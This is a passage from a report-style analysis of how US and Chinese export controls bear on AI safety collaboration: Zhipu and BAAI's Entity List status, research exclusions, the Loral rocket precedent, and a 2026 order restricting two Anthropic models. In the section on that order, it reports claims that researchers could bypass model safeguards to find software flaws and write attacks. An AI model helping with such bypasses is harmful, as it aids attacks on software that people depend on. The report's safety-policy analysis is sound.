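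The partners could agree on a written list of the methods the developer will explain and mark those it has already published. The developer's lawyers could check the rest before anyone travels. The Counterespionage Law would still apply to the unpublished methods, so the visitors should also get the developer's written permission.

### How the draft came about

Officials had been discussing the controls since June, according to Gradient Flow's *What We Actually Know About China's AI Export Controls* (2026). The commerce ministry led the closed-door talks with companies including Alibaba, ByteDance and Zhipu. The options ranged from light registration for basic tools to keeping the most capable future models inside China, and officials had not yet decided at the time.

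Liu Jing and Liu Hongmei, two lawyers from the Beijing firm Dacheng who joined the discussions, told Yuyuan Tantian that the ministries had kept adjusting the AI entries as the industry changed and had adopted many of the companies' suggestions. The companies now want clearer guidance on how to comply. The October draft is much milder than the strictest option in the earlier talks, because a developer could still publish its strongest model after getting an automatic licence.

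The ministry calls the revision routine and says it is not aimed at any country. It says that non-state actors or malicious groups could use automated malware against critical infrastructure and defence systems, and that controls help keep AI under human control. It also says it wants to encourage open-source development.

Nanfengchuang gives more weight to Meta's attempt to buy Manus after Manus moved to Singapore. Manus called off the deal in August, after China's investment-review office prohibited it. The magazine argues that the new list lets the government say in advance which technologies companies may not take with them when they move abroad. Outbound investment rules in force since 1 July also extend the technology export rules to transfers that form part of an investment abroad, according to Zhong Lun's *China's Export Control Landscape in the First Half of 2026* (2026). A Chinese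 laboratory that opened a safety team in London and sent its methods there would have to check the investment rules too.

The ministry's safety argument explains the ban on malware technology well but the rules on large models less well. A world ranking measures commercial strength as much as danger, and a government worried mainly about misuse would be unlikely to offer automatic licences for publishing the weights of the strongest models. The rules on large models make more sense as a way to stop a foreign company from buying technology that its developer has kept private.

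Yuyuan Tantian also argues that testing a model costs far less than training one, and that open weights let safety researchers around the world find problems and build tools. Foreign testers might find this useful. The article has no legal force, but a Chinese partner could show it to an administrator who is nervous about foreign involvement.

### How much would change

Analysts disagree about how much the draft matters. The Chinese experts quoted by Global Times expect it not to impede technological exchange. Leonhard Xu of Sinolytics, a Berlin consultancy, said that export control in most cases does not mean a ban, according to China Money Network's *China Proposes New Export Controls on AI Technology Amid US Trade Truce Uncertainty* (2026). He added that an announcement this broad would take time to assess. Ting Peng, a trade lawyer at BZW, said that registration applies to more than ordinary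 technology transfers and could affect investments, intellectual property deals and company takeovers.

These views are compatible because they concern different activities. Very little would change for researchers who use published weights or an API. The draft would most affect researchers who need pre-release weights or unpublished training methods, and it would give Chinese developers another reason to refuse such requests.

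It is harder to predict what developers will choose to publish. Gradient Flow did not expect Chinese open models to disappear but warned against taking every future release for granted. Even an automatic licence gives officials a chance to intervene, and a developer that expects questions might keep a model closed. The releases by DeepSeek and MiniMax suggest this has not happened so far, but they took place under the registration duty, before any licence requirement.

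The draft could also affect collaboration if the United States retaliates with restrictions of its own. Wendy Cutler, a former US trade negotiator, told reporters that this might happen soon and that the proposal showed how fragile the trade truce between the two countries was.

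## Working with a listed company: Zhipu and the US Entity List

China's technology rules limit what a developer in Beijing can send abroad, and American export rules limit what it can receive. The American rules are strictest for organisations on the Entity List. The US added Zhipu to the list in January 2025, less than eight months after the company signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments. Foreigners can still work with Zhipu's safety staff, but they have to check whether the work involves giving the company something.

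### The January 2025 listing

A rule in the Federal Register (2025) added the main company, Beijing Zhipu Huazhang Technology, and nine related companies in Beijing, Hangzhou, Nanjing, Shanghai and Shenzhen to the Entity List, effective 16 January 2025. The stated reason was that the ten companies advance China's military modernisation by developing and integrating advanced AI research. Anyone sending them any item subject to the EAR now needs a licence. BIS reviews applications under a "presumption of denial", so it will refuse unless the applicant persuades it otherwise.

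A committee of officials from the Commerce, State, Defense and Energy departments, and where appropriate the Treasury, decides who goes on the list. It can add an organisation by majority vote but must be unanimous to remove one, so a single department can keep a company listed. To add an organisation, the committee must have reasonable cause to believe, based on specific facts, that the organisation has acted against US national security or foreign policy interests or poses a significant risk of doing so. BIS did not publish the facts about Zhipu, and its explanation is barely longer than a sentence, so outsiders cannot really judge whether it is right.

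Entities are sometimes removed from the list. The same rule removed three Indian nuclear bodies, partly to make joint energy research easier. All the departments had a foreign policy reason to agree about India, but they seem unlikely to find one for Zhipu at the moment.

### The Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence

BIS listed the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence on 25 March 2025. According to BIS's *Additions to the Entity List* (2025), the Academy and Beijing Innovation Wisdom Technology had acquired or tried to acquire American items to support China's military modernisation, and had developed large AI models and advanced chips for defence purposes. This listing complicates AI safety work more than Zhipu's does, because the Academy organises safety meetings and belongs to CnAISDA, the network that represents China abroad on AI safety.

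The Academy faces the same licence requirement and presumption of denial as Zhipu. Its entry also has a "footnote 4", which extends the requirement to some foreign-made products that depend on American technology. The footnote probably matters more for chips and servers than for research software. Geopolitechs' *Zhipu AI* reported in January 2025 that Zhipu also had the footnote, but the published entries for the ten Zhipu companies do not include it.

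### The replies, and where things stand

Zhipu said in a statement, which Geopolitechs translated in full, that the decision lacked factual basis. It said the listing would not materially affect its business because it controlled all the core technology for its models, and it promised to keep to "the highest safety standards".

The Academy said it was shocked that a private non-profit research institution could be listed, and urged the US to withdraw a "wrong decision", according to MLex's *China's AI institute BAAI opposes US entity list inclusion* (2025). It also pointed to its openness. Cheng's *Beijing AI academy slams inclusion on US Entity List* (2025) reported that the Academy had released about 200 models, with more than 600 million downloads, and had taken part in international dialogues on AI safety.

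These replies do not settle much, because an organisation can publish models and also do defence work, and the Academy's claim to be private seems inconsistent with its government backing. But BIS has published no evidence to weigh against the denials.

Zhipu's prediction about its business has held up fairly well. The company listed on the Hong Kong stock exchange in January 2026, and the Chinese technology site DoNews reported its open release of GLM-5 the following month. By September it had raised about $5 billion in new financing, according to TechNode's *Z.ai completes around US$5 billion financing for next-generation GLM models* (2026). However, the financing does not show how many chips Zhipu has had to do without.

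No notice removing either organisation appears to have been published, so both were still on the list in early December 2026. A listed body can ask for removal by writing to the committee in English with supporting documents. BIS's *Entity List FAQs* (2016, last updated November 2025) gives the committee 30 days to review a request after receiving it, though BIS's checks beforehand can take longer. It is unclear whether Zhipu or the Academy has filed a formal request.

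ITHome's *智谱：公司英文名称已变更为Z.AI Co,Ltd* (2026) reported in July that Zhipu had changed its English name to Z.AI Co., Ltd. and kept its Chinese name. The licence requirement still applies under the new name. The original 2025 entry gives "Zhipu AI" and "Beijing Knowledge Atlas Technology" as the company's other names, so a university that searches it for "Z.AI" could wrongly conclude that the company is unlisted.

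### What the listing controls

The Entity List controls exports to the listed body, reexports from one foreign country to another, and transfers within a country. It is separate from the Treasury's much stricter SDN list. BIS says an American company can deal with a listed entity, but calls every such transaction a "red flag", a warning sign that calls for extra checks.

| Activity with Zhipu or the Academy | Effect of the listing |
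|---|---|
| Meeting staff or reading papers | No licence needed |
| Downloading published models | No licence needed |
| Buying a service, or paying for research | No licence needed, unless the money finances an unlawful export |
| Giving a computer or a test kit | Licence needed if the item is subject to the EAR |
| Sharing private code or unpublished know-how | Licence needed if the material is subject to the EAR |
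| Hiring a former employee | Allowed, with extra checks |

Under US export law, an American foundation could pay Zhipu to study model safety, but it would need a licence to give Zhipu an American server for the same study. However, China's Overseas NGO Law makes it very hard for a foreign charity to fund a company.

Testing a Zhipu model through the company's own online service can create an export risk that running the published weights on one's own computers avoids. A tester who sends ordinary questions is unlikely to be exporting anything that matters, but one who tests how well the model repairs software might upload a private program to a listed company's servers. A programmer who uses Zhipu's coding service at work runs the same risk.

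The restrictions also apply to Zhipu's staff when they travel. An American can sell a visiting Zhipu engineer a laptop in California unless there is reason to think the engineer will take it home unlawfully, but showing the same engineer private source code may be a deemed export and need a licence. BIS applies an employer's restrictions to its employees, officers and trustees, so a professor with posts at both Tsinghua and Zhipu should probably be treated as part of Zhipu. However, BIS does not regard students at a listed university as part of the institution.

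A transfer can also reach a listed body indirectly. As far as is known, CnAISDA is not on the list, and the Academy's membership does not make CnAISDA's other members restricted. But if an American gave CnAISDA a private testing tool knowing that the Academy would use it, the Academy would be an end user and the licence requirement would apply.

### Published information

Most joint safety research can avoid the licence requirement through two exclusions. Material that qualifies for either is not subject to the EAR, so the recipient's Entity List status does not matter.

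One exclusion covers published information. Under section 734.7 of the Code of Federal Regulations (2024), unclassified technology or software counts as published once the public can get it, free or for a fee, without restrictions on passing it on. It can be published on a public website, in a library, in a journal that anyone may subscribe to, or through unrestricted distribution at an open conference.

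The section also lets authors send an unpublished manuscript, dataset or algorithm to co-authors, including foreign ones, if they intend to make it public once a journal or conference accepts it. On the same condition, they may send it to journal editors and reviewers, researchers doing fundamental research, and the organisers of open meetings.

Safety researchers can lose this protection when they restrict access to their work as a precaution. For example, benchmarks of dangerous biology questions are often available only to people who apply and pass a check. A technical talk at a closed-door dialogue may also lose the protection, because the exclusion refers to gatherings that are open to the interested public. A speaker at such an event with Zhipu staff present should keep to material that is already public or that the speaker is about to publish.

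Encryption software has separate conditions and can remain subject to the EAR even after publication. Few safety tools contain their own encryption, but a developer of secure systems for storing model weights would need to check whether the EAR still applies.

### Fundamental research

The other exclusion covers technology and software that result from fundamental research and that the researchers intend to publish. Section 734.8, which BIS reproduces as *"Technology" or "software" that arises during, or results from, fundamental research*, defines fundamental research as research in science, engineering or mathematics whose results are ordinarily published and shared broadly, and for which the researchers have accepted no restrictions for proprietary or national security reasons. The research does not have to be theoretical, and both company and university staff can do it.

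BIS confirms that an American company may do this kind of research with a university on the Entity List. Its answer mentions only universities, but the reasoning should apply to Zhipu too, because the exclusion depends on the research, not the partner.

Researchers can lose the exclusion in several ways:

- **Secrecy terms.** If the researchers agree to keep a result or method private, that material becomes subject to the EAR. The exclusion returns if the restriction later expires or the parties remove it.
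- **Sponsor approval.** A sponsor may check a paper for its own confidential information, or delay it briefly to protect a patent. A general right to refuse publication goes beyond both.
- **Limits on who may take part.** Berkeley Lab, an American national laboratory, tells its staff that accepting citizenship-based limits on the research team also forfeits the exclusion. A private funder that bars Chinese citizens from a project as a precaution could therefore make the results harder to share.
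- **Existing controlled software.** The exclusion covers what comes out of the research and does not extend to controlled material that goes into it. If a team gives Zhipu a private tool so that the research can begin, the tool still needs a licence.

The rule on sponsors creates a particular difficulty with Chinese partners. Zhipu may need to clear a paper internally, and perhaps with officials, to comply with China's secrecy and technology export rules. That kind of review is not obviously among the types that section 734.8 accepts. If Zhipu only checks its own contribution before sending it, the American side has probably not accepted a restriction. A contract that lets Zhipu or a Chinese ministry block the whole paper looks much more like a restriction.

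### Writing a safety paper with a Zhipu researcher

Suppose a computer scientist at an American university wants to write a paper with a Zhipu researcher in Beijing about training models to refuse requests for help with biological weapons. The project has no federal funding, and both authors want to publish.

On their first call, they can discuss published work and ideas they intend to put in the paper, choose a question and divide up the tasks. The American should not describe a filtering method that her laboratory wants to keep private, because unpublished advice given aloud can also be an export. After the call, it would help to record that both sides intend to publish all the methods and results, because the exclusions depend on that intention.

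The next step is to exchange a draft. Section 734.7 directly protects this exchange because the Zhipu researcher is a foreign co-author and the co-authors intend to publish. It also protects the data and algorithms that will appear with the paper.

Papers on biological weapons usually leave something out, however. They might report refusal rates but withhold the prompts that got dangerous answers, so that nobody can copy them. This is good practice, but the withheld prompts are then not intended for publication, and the American cannot send them to Zhipu without a licence if they contain technology subject to the EAR. She could keep that part of the work at her university while the Zhipu researcher writes separate prompts in Beijing, and the two could compare totals. Neither could check the other's prompts, which would weaken the paper a little.

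The project is most likely to break US export rules through shared private code. The American's laboratory might have a private program that tests a model and grades its answers. If she adds her co-author to the online folder that holds it, she has given the program to a Zhipu employee. The fundamental research exclusion does not cover the program, because it existed before the project. She has three reasonable options: post the program publicly before sharing it, write new code that both authors will publish with the paper, or run the tests herself and send the results. The first is simplest if the program belongs to the laboratory, but she has no right to publish any software in it that is licensed from an American company.

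Receiving code from Zhipu is less of a problem under US law, because BIS has no authority over imports, though China's export and data rules would still apply. Sending a corrected copy of Zhipu's private code back from the United States could require a licence. The American could instead describe the error in the paper, or the two could agree to publish the code.

Once the paper and its code are online, the licence requirement no longer applies to them, although a conference may have its own rules about authors from listed organisations. If Zhipu's engineers later ask her how to adapt the method to their next model, her answer may contain unpublished know-how, to which the requirement could still apply.

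A British researcher using only British tools would avoid these problems, unless they sent the files from a computer in the United States.

### Why universities may refuse anyway

American institutions often set stricter limits than the law does. Berkeley Lab's *Steps and Considerations for Review of Transactions and Activities* covers visits, guest lectures, gifts and joint research with listed entities. The lab generally declines them, and its divisional leaders must approve any exception. Even when the export review finds no legal obstacle, the leaders weigh political and reputational risks and the possible effect on federal funding. The document suggests asking visitors who is paying for the work and whether they have ties to their government or its military.

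The University of South Florida's *Resources for SRAs* is stricter than BIS's own answer about listed universities. Its guidance for research administrators states that the fundamental research exclusion does not cover collaboration with listed prohibited or debarred parties, so an administrator who follows it would stop the joint paper at the first call.

Some of this caution comes from experience. Export Compliance Daily's *Trends in University Disclosures Include Possible Entity List Violations, Biohazards, BIS Says* (2024) reported that universities had disclosed their own possible violations to BIS, including nine disclosures about deemed exports. In one case, Indiana University admitted illegally exporting genetically modified fruit flies that carried a controlled toxin. BIS did not fine the university but imposed conditions such as more staff training. BIS seems fairly lenient towards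 universities that report themselves, but a researcher would still have to explain the mistake to an employer that had advised against the project.

A researcher seeking permission to work with Zhipu will probably do better with a specific plan than with a general request. The researcher can state in the plan that all the code will be public and that nobody will have access to the university's network, and can attach the relevant answer from BIS.

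### The Affiliates Rule

At present the Entity List applies to the organisations it names and their branches and operating divisions. It does not automatically cover separately incorporated subsidiaries, but nobody may use one as a front for the listed parent. Zhipu has created such companies since 2025. Sina's *智谱AI于浙江成立智谱新篇科技公司* (2026) reported in June that Zhipu had set up a wholly owned subsidiary, Zhejiang Zhipu Xinpian Technology, with registered capital of 450 million yuan. The subsidiary is not among the ten entities named in the January 2025 rule.

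BIS tried to close this gap in September 2025 with its Affiliates Rule, which extended the restrictions to any foreign entity in which listed parties own 50 percent or more. Egan, Fisch and colleagues explain in *BIS Suspends Affiliates Rule for One Year* that the test counts indirect ownership and adds together the shares of different listed owners. The rule was in force for about six weeks before BIS suspended it on 10 November 2025, under a trade deal in which China also suspended new export controls on rare earths.

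The suspension was due to end on 9 November 2026. Four days earlier, BIS filed *Extension of the Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls for Affiliates* (2026), which delays the rule's return by two more months. The notice uses both "until" and "through" 10 January 2027, so a careful exporter should treat 10 January as the first day the rule might apply. The rule returns automatically unless BIS acts again. China extended the suspension of its own measures against certain American companies for the same two months, according to Xinhua's *China extends suspension of unreliable entity list measures on certain U.S. firms* (2026). This suggests that the next decision will depend more on the trade talks than on anything Zhipu does.

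The table shows how the rule's return would affect the kinds of organisation a safety researcher might meet. The ownership shares are invented.

| Organisation | Now | If the rule returns |
|---|---|---|
| Laboratory that is a division of Zhipu | Restricted | Restricted |
| Zhipu's wholly owned Zhejiang company | Not restricted by itself | Restricted |
| Spin-off owned 30 percent by a listed university and 20 percent by Zhipu | Not restricted by itself | Restricted, because the shares add up to 50 percent |
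| Spin-off owned 40 percent by Zhipu and 60 percent by unlisted investors | Not restricted by itself | Not restricted by itself |
| Unlisted university that owns shares in Zhipu | Not restricted by itself | Not restricted by itself |

The change would affect university spin-offs most. Some Chinese universities are on the Entity List, and a company that a listed university founded and still controls would immediately become restricted, even if it works only on medical software. The rule does not extend from a listed company to its owners, so Zhipu's listing would not restrict Tsinghua, the university it grew out of.

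Joint laboratories are harder to classify. Many are agreements between two institutions and have no shares, so the 50 percent test cannot apply. If the laboratory is part of Zhipu, the listing already covers it. If it belongs to an unlisted university, an American partner can send the university software on ordinary terms, but the university would need a licence to pass that software to Zhipu staff working in the same laboratory. The Affiliates Rule would change this only if the partners had set up a company to run the laboratory and listed owners held at least half of it.

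Ownership can be hard to trace. Eastmoney's *智谱、杭州国资等成立智能创投合伙企业* (2026) reported in October that Zhipu's Zhejiang company, a Hangzhou investment company and others had formed a 1 billion yuan investment partnership, but did not give their shares. If Zhipu's side holds half, the partnership would become restricted, and so might a start-up in which the partnership took a large enough stake. Egan and colleagues advise companies to use the suspension to fill gaps in their knowledge of ownership. A research group could do the same by asking each Chinese partner for a list of shareholders before January.

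A project under way when the rule returns might have little time to adjust. When BIS listed Zhipu, it allowed shipments already in transit to arrive under the old rules until 18 February 2025. A research team that sends its code in monthly instalments would still need a licence for the next one.

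## Giving unpublished technical help: from the Loral rocket case to AI safety advice

An American can break US export law by giving advice, even without transferring any equipment or software. In the best-known precedent, engineers helped China find out why a rocket had crashed.

### The 1996 crash review

On 15 February 1996 a Chinese Long March 3B rocket hit a hillside 22 seconds after liftoff. It was carrying a communications satellite built by the American company Space Systems/Loral. Chinese officials reported six deaths in a nearby village, and other estimates put the toll at about 100. Two other Long March launches with American-built satellites had failed in the previous 38 months, and insurers demanded an independent review of the Chinese investigation.

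China's state launch company invited a Loral vice-president to chair the review. He recruited engineers from Loral, its competitor Hughes and Europe, as well as several retired experts. They met Chinese engineers in Palo Alto and Beijing, and in May Loral faxed their report of about 200 pages to the launch company. Loral had licences for the launch but none for investigating a failure. A Defense Department analyst learned of the review from a trade newspaper, and the State Department told the companies to stop.

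The Chinese investigators had blamed a broken wire in one part of the guidance unit. The reviewers replied that this did not explain all the flight data, named two other possible faults and recommended tests. Chinese engineers ran tests and settled on one of the alternatives. In their report, the reviewers also urged better quality control and raised concerns about safety around the launch site.

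The US government was concerned about missiles because China's rocket and missile programmes shared engineers, so better ways of finding faults in one could improve the other. US agencies disagreed about how much harm the review had done. The CIA found that the report gave away no significant missile technology, while the Defense Department thought it had very likely led the Chinese to the real fault. A joint team concluded in 1998 that China might have found the fault sooner because of the report, but it was most worried that the Chinese had seen how Western engineers diagnose failures. Loral denied that any of China's announced improvements came from the review.

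Loral had a commercial motive as well as a safety one. Defense officials told The Washington Times (2002) that more reliable Chinese rockets would cut Loral's insurance costs.

Loral settled with the U.S. Department of State in January 2002 through a consent agreement, neither admitting nor denying the allegations. It accepted a $20 million penalty, made up of $14 million in payments over seven years and $6 million for better compliance. Hughes and Boeing, which had bought Hughes's satellite business in 2000, settled on 4 March 2003 for $32 million. According to SpaceNews, that agreement covered 123 charges, including some over an earlier launch failure in 1995, and consisted of $20 million in cash and $12 million for compliance. In a joint statement published by Boeing (2003), they accepted that Hughes's satellite business should have obtained a licence before giving Chinese nationals any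 analysis of a launch failure. CBS News reported that a Justice Department investigation of all three companies led to no criminal charges.

### Military rules and civilian rules

The State Department brought these cases under the International Traffic in Arms Regulations (ITAR), which cover weapons and other military items. The ITAR control "defense services" as well as objects and documents. The New Mexico Consortium's *Export Control Definitions* describes a defense service as helping foreign persons, including by training them, with tasks such as designing, testing or repairing a military item.

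Such help can require a licence even if everything the adviser says is public. At the reviewers' first meeting, a Loral manager told them they could discuss public information without a licence. State Department officials later said this was wrong. They explained that a person may give a foreigner an encyclopedia article, but an experienced engineer who uses the same article to guide a technical discussion may be performing a defense service. Loral accepted this reading in its settlement.

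AI safety advice will nearly always fall under the EAR instead, because a chatbot is not a weapon. The EAR have no general control on services. They mainly restrict the information an adviser passes on, and they generally exclude published information and fundamental research, as the Zhipu example showed. Loral's penalty therefore does not mean that a safety researcher who explains a public paper in Beijing is breaking the law.

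The ITAR could still apply to a researcher who advised on a military system, or whose tests contained information about biological agents modified for military use. The State Department's policy is to refuse licences for China.

### When advice becomes an export

Under the EAR, the Bureau of Industry and Security defines "technology" as information necessary for the development, production, use or repair of an item, in any form, including speech. General advice on how to organise a company's safety team is probably not technology, but an unpublished training recipe probably is.

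Someone "releases" technology by telling a foreigner about it, writing it down for them or letting them see something that reveals it. A visitor who reads private source code on a colleague's screen has received it. Giving someone a password can also require a licence if the giver knows it will let them reach controlled material. Sending or storing securely encrypted files is not an export, but this exemption does not cover files that someone deliberately stores in China, so relying on it for a laptop taken to Beijing would be risky.

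A deemed export is a release of technology or source code to a foreign national inside the United States, and the person's nationality is determined by their most recent citizenship or permanent residence. A researcher born in Shanghai who later became Canadian counts as Canadian, and permanent residents of the United States do not count as foreign. The rule does not cover compiled programs, so a Chinese postdoc in Boston can run a private testing program whose source code she may need a licence to read. A similar rule applies abroad, for instance when a London laboratory shows American technology to a Chinese employee.

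A British method that draws on controlled American technology is generally outside the EAR if the American part makes up no more than 25 percent of its value. The British team must file a report with BIS before relying on this rule, and know-how is hard to value.

Two exclusions in the Bureau of Industry and Security's Export Administration Regulations (EAR) could help safety work. The EAR do not cover what a university teaches in its regular catalogue courses. They also do not cover most uncontrolled technology that people release while developing a standard, as long as they intend to publish the standard. An American could therefore explain an unpublished testing method to Zhipu staff in a standards committee, but might need a licence to explain it to them outside the committee.

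Exporting technology on BIS's control list to China often requires a licence, even if the recipient is not on the Entity List. Cremean (2025) found in *AI Export Controls* that existing controls on AI software covered only niche closed models.

### Limits on what US persons may support

Section 744.6 of the EAR applies to people rather than items. Under *Restrictions on specific activities of “U.S. persons”* (eCFR), US persons need a licence to support certain activities, including work on nuclear weapons and missiles in China, chemical and biological weapons anywhere, and Chinese military intelligence. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Expansion of Certain End-Use and End-User Controls* (2021) added military intelligence to these restrictions under a 2018 law.

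Under section 744.6, US persons are American citizens, permanent residents, certain refugees, American organisations and their foreign branches, and anyone in the United States. A Chinese postdoc in Boston is therefore a US person under this section, although the deemed export rule treats the same postdoc as a foreigner.

"Support" includes any contract, service or employment that the person knows may assist one of the listed activities. This part of the rule applies even if the adviser uses no American technology and shares only published information, which brings the EAR close to the military rules that applied to Loral. BIS will normally refuse a licence to support military intelligence, and will refuse one for the weapons activities if the support would make a material contribution to them.

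In May 2025 the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) explained how this applies to AI. According to WilmerHale's *US Export Controls on “AI Diffusion” Officially Paused* (2025), a US person may need a licence to help train a model for a company headquartered in China if they know the model will be used for weapons of mass destruction or military intelligence. BIS warned that exporters cannot avoid the rules through deliberate ignorance. It also said it might add foreign organisations that train such models for Chinese companies to the Entity List, even if they had broken no rule. A British safety group could therefore lose access to American technology because of work that was legal for it to do.

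Section 744.6 does not restrict help to most of the Chinese armed forces unless the work concerns weapons of mass destruction or missiles. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *End-Use and End-User Based Export Controls, Including U.S. Persons Activities Controls* (July 2024) proposed adding military end users, military production and intelligence services more broadly. The text in force in August 2026 did not include these additions. If the Bureau adopted them, an American who advised a laboratory with ordinary army contracts could need a licence.

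BIS can also tell a particular person that an activity needs a licence. It can do this orally, followed by a written notice within two working days, so an adviser could learn in the middle of a project that the work now needs a licence.

### Four kinds of safety help

The table assumes that an American wants to give unpublished help to a Chinese organisation and has no reason to think it will assist weapons programmes or military intelligence.

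| Help | Unlisted Chinese university | Zhipu or the Beijing Academy |
|---|---|---|
| Private evaluation tool | Probably no licence | Licence needed |
| Advice on securing model weights | Probably no licence, unless it includes controlled encryption technology | Licence needed for unpublished know-how |
| Training on reducing harmful outputs | Probably no licence | Licence needed for unpublished methods |
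| Biological or cyber test questions | Licence needed if the material is on the control list | Licence needed if the material is subject to the EAR |

As in the Zhipu example, a tester can run the evaluation tool at home and send only the scores, which are unlikely to be necessary for developing anything. Explaining why the model failed and how to fix it is much closer to what the rocket reviewers did. That explanation could well count as technology for developing the model, so giving it to Zhipu could require a licence.

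Advice on securing weights often consists of familiar measures, such as limiting who can copy the files and recording every attempt. An adviser who keeps to published guidance is not exporting technology. Sharing details of how an American developer protects its own weights could be an export, though the developer would probably object before BIS did. Advice on securing weights is also politically difficult, because measures that keep out criminals would keep out American intelligence agencies too.

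No entry on the control list seems to cover methods for training a model to refuse dangerous requests. That could change without a new law. BIS withdrew its 2025 rule on exporting advanced model weights, but *Sovereign by necessity* (2026) points out that the legal authority behind it remains. Section 744.6 may also apply to an American who takes a job on a Chinese developer's safety team, since "support" includes employment. If she learned that the developer was adapting the same model for military intelligence, she might need a licence to continue, even if she worked only on refusals.

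Biological test questions are the most likely to need a licence regardless of who receives them. *How U.S. Export Controls Risk Undermining Biosecurity* (Bloomfield, Khawam and Schnabel, 2025) explains that the EAR control private information about how to produce listed pathogens and toxins, such as Nipah virus and ricin. A question can contain such information, and so can a model's answer, even if the model learned only from public sources. Sharing either with a foreign colleague in San Francisco can be a deemed export. Many biological technologies can be exported without a licence to members of the Australia Group, whose 43 participants coordinate controls on chemical and biological materials, but China is not a member.

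It is also unclear whether testing itself could break section 744.6, since an American who gets a model to describe how to modify a pathogen for use as a weapon might have assisted in designing one. Bloomfield and colleagues think she would not have, because the purpose is to prevent misuse, but they want BIS to confirm this. The August 2026 text of the section has no exception for safety testing. OpenAI asked the White House in October 2025 for general authorisations to test models for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks.

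Bloomfield and colleagues also propose an exception that would let approved organisations work with foreign specialists, but suggest limiting it to people from low-risk countries. Chinese partners would probably not qualify, so the reform would make it easier for Americans to run tests with British colleagues but not with Chinese ones.

Cyber questions vary more. How a common type of attack works is usually public knowledge, but private tools for breaking into computers, and the know-how for making them, may be on the control list. The EAR treat "vulnerability disclosure" separately, and the Bureau of Industry and Security's definition covers reporting a flaw to whoever is responsible for fixing it. Telling a Chinese developer about a flaw in its own agent software fits that definition well, but sending the developer working attacks to see whether its model can use them does not.

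### Does safety help make a rival stronger?

*How Might the United States Engage with China on AI Security* (2025), a commentary from the American think tank RAND, argues for caution about technical help because many AI safety techniques also make systems more capable. It accepts that the United States has an interest in safe Chinese AI, and notes that during the Cold War Washington shared technology for locks that prevent unauthorised use of nuclear weapons, even with the Soviet Union.

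Some AI safety techniques can also serve other purposes. Training a model on human ratings can make it refuse dangerous requests, but it can also make it follow Communist Party ideology. A test of hacking ability can be used to train models to hack. Research into how models work internally has in a few cases inspired more efficient designs, which would particularly help Chinese developers who cannot buy enough advanced chips.

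RAND also worries that an army might put a more reliable model into weapons systems too early. American officials did not share locks for nuclear weapons with Pakistan partly because they feared that Pakistan would then keep its weapons at higher readiness. *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (2025) adds that joint work could expose sensitive information about strategic technology and give a rival opportunities to do harm.

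RAND therefore prefers to discuss risk management, agreed danger thresholds and incident reporting. The United States could learn from China about incident reporting, which all three Chinese AI regulations in force at the time required in some form. These subjects are also the easiest to discuss under the EAR, because little of what people say about them counts as technology under those rules.

The main reply is that unsafe models are a shared danger, since people worldwide run Chinese open-weight models. Supporters of cooperation add that most safety methods are already public. This is a good answer for training on human ratings, which researchers have described in papers for years, and US export law largely exempts published information. RAND concedes that Chinese researchers would probably discover most of the same techniques in time, but replies that a lead of even a few months could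 matter if progress speeds up. Cremean doubts that controls on AI software would do much to slow the technology's spread.

The strength of each side's argument depends on why the help is unpublished. RAND's worry is strong when a company keeps a training method secret because it makes the company's models better than its competitors'. The worry is much weaker when a method is unpublished only because nobody has written it up. Biology questions are kept private because they are dangerous, and the main risk is that a terrorist gets them, whether from a Chinese laboratory or an American one.

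The rocket case only partly supports the cautious side. It shows that help with finding faults can carry over to weapons, and skill in diagnosing why a model misbehaves could be just as general. But the joint team found that China might have reached the answer sooner with the help, and the agencies never agreed on how much that mattered.

Applying for a licence would not have solved Loral's problem either, because the Defense Department later said it would have opposed one. A safety researcher who wants to help Zhipu faces a similar obstacle, because licence applications are subject to a presumption of denial. Publishing the method first is usually more realistic, but it is not an option for the biology questions.

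## Access to American models and computing power: the 2026 orders

Chinese safety researchers test American models, and some rent American chips in data centres outside China. For years both practices raised few questions under US export law, because the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) had told companies that using software or computers remotely was not an export. The department departed from that position twice in 2026. An order in June shut off two Anthropic models for 18 days, and a November rule, still in force, restricts data centres that rent advanced chips to Chinese customers.

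### The June order

On 12 June 2026, Anthropic, the American company that makes the Claude models, received a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick. The letter required the company to get a licence before exporting or transferring its two most capable models, Fable and Mythos, to any foreign person. According to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), the requirement applied even to Anthropic's own foreign employees in the United States.

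The letter gave no details of the security concern. Press reports traced it to an American company that had told officials researchers could bypass the models' safeguards and use the models to find unknown software flaws and write working attacks. *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (Baran, 2026) attributes the warning to Amazon executives and to reviewers at the National Security Agency.

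Anthropic thought the evidence was weak. Its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) described a demonstration that had turned up a few minor flaws, all already known, which other public models could find without any bypass. The UK's AI Security Institute and others had tested Fable's safeguards for thousands of hours before launch and found no jailbreak that worked broadly, though Anthropic conceded that someone would probably find one eventually. Officials had published neither the order nor their reasons, so outsiders could not judge the dispute.

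Anthropic could not block only foreigners at short notice, so it switched off both models for everyone, including Americans. Its older models kept working.

On 26 June Lutnick exempted "certain trusted partners", their foreign employees and Anthropic's foreign staff from the licence requirement for Mythos 5 but not for Fable 5. The partners were American organisations that run or defend critical infrastructure. On the same day another AI developer, at the government's request, released new models first to a small group whose names it had shared with officials. Foreign safety researchers are unlikely to be among the first to get access through such arrangements.

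Commerce withdrew the requirement completely on 30 June; Digital Policy Alert's *United States government adopted export control directive to suspend access* (2026) gives the same date. In return, according to Baran, Anthropic had agreed to look for and report security risks, work with the government on how it releases current and future models, and disclose malicious activity involving Fable or Mythos. Commerce reserved the right to bring the requirement back. Anthropic began restoring Fable 5 on 1 July.

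### Was using a model an export?

Lawyers call this kind of private notice an "is-informed" letter. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* (2026) explains that Commerce has sent such letters fairly regularly to chip exporters, usually about particular customers in China. This letter, by contrast, covered every foreigner in the world.

Lutnick relied on two provisions. Section 4817 of the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 lets Commerce impose interim controls on emerging or foundational technologies that are essential to national security. Section 744.22 of the EAR lets BIS require a licence when there is an unacceptable risk that an item will reach military intelligence in certain countries, including China and Russia.

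According to Mayer Brown, the order was the first time Commerce had treated an AI model itself as a controlled item and use through an API as a release of technology. The earlier rule on AI models had covered only their weights. The EAR's definition of technology requires an item that the technology is needed to develop, produce or use, but Lutnick did not identify one for the models.

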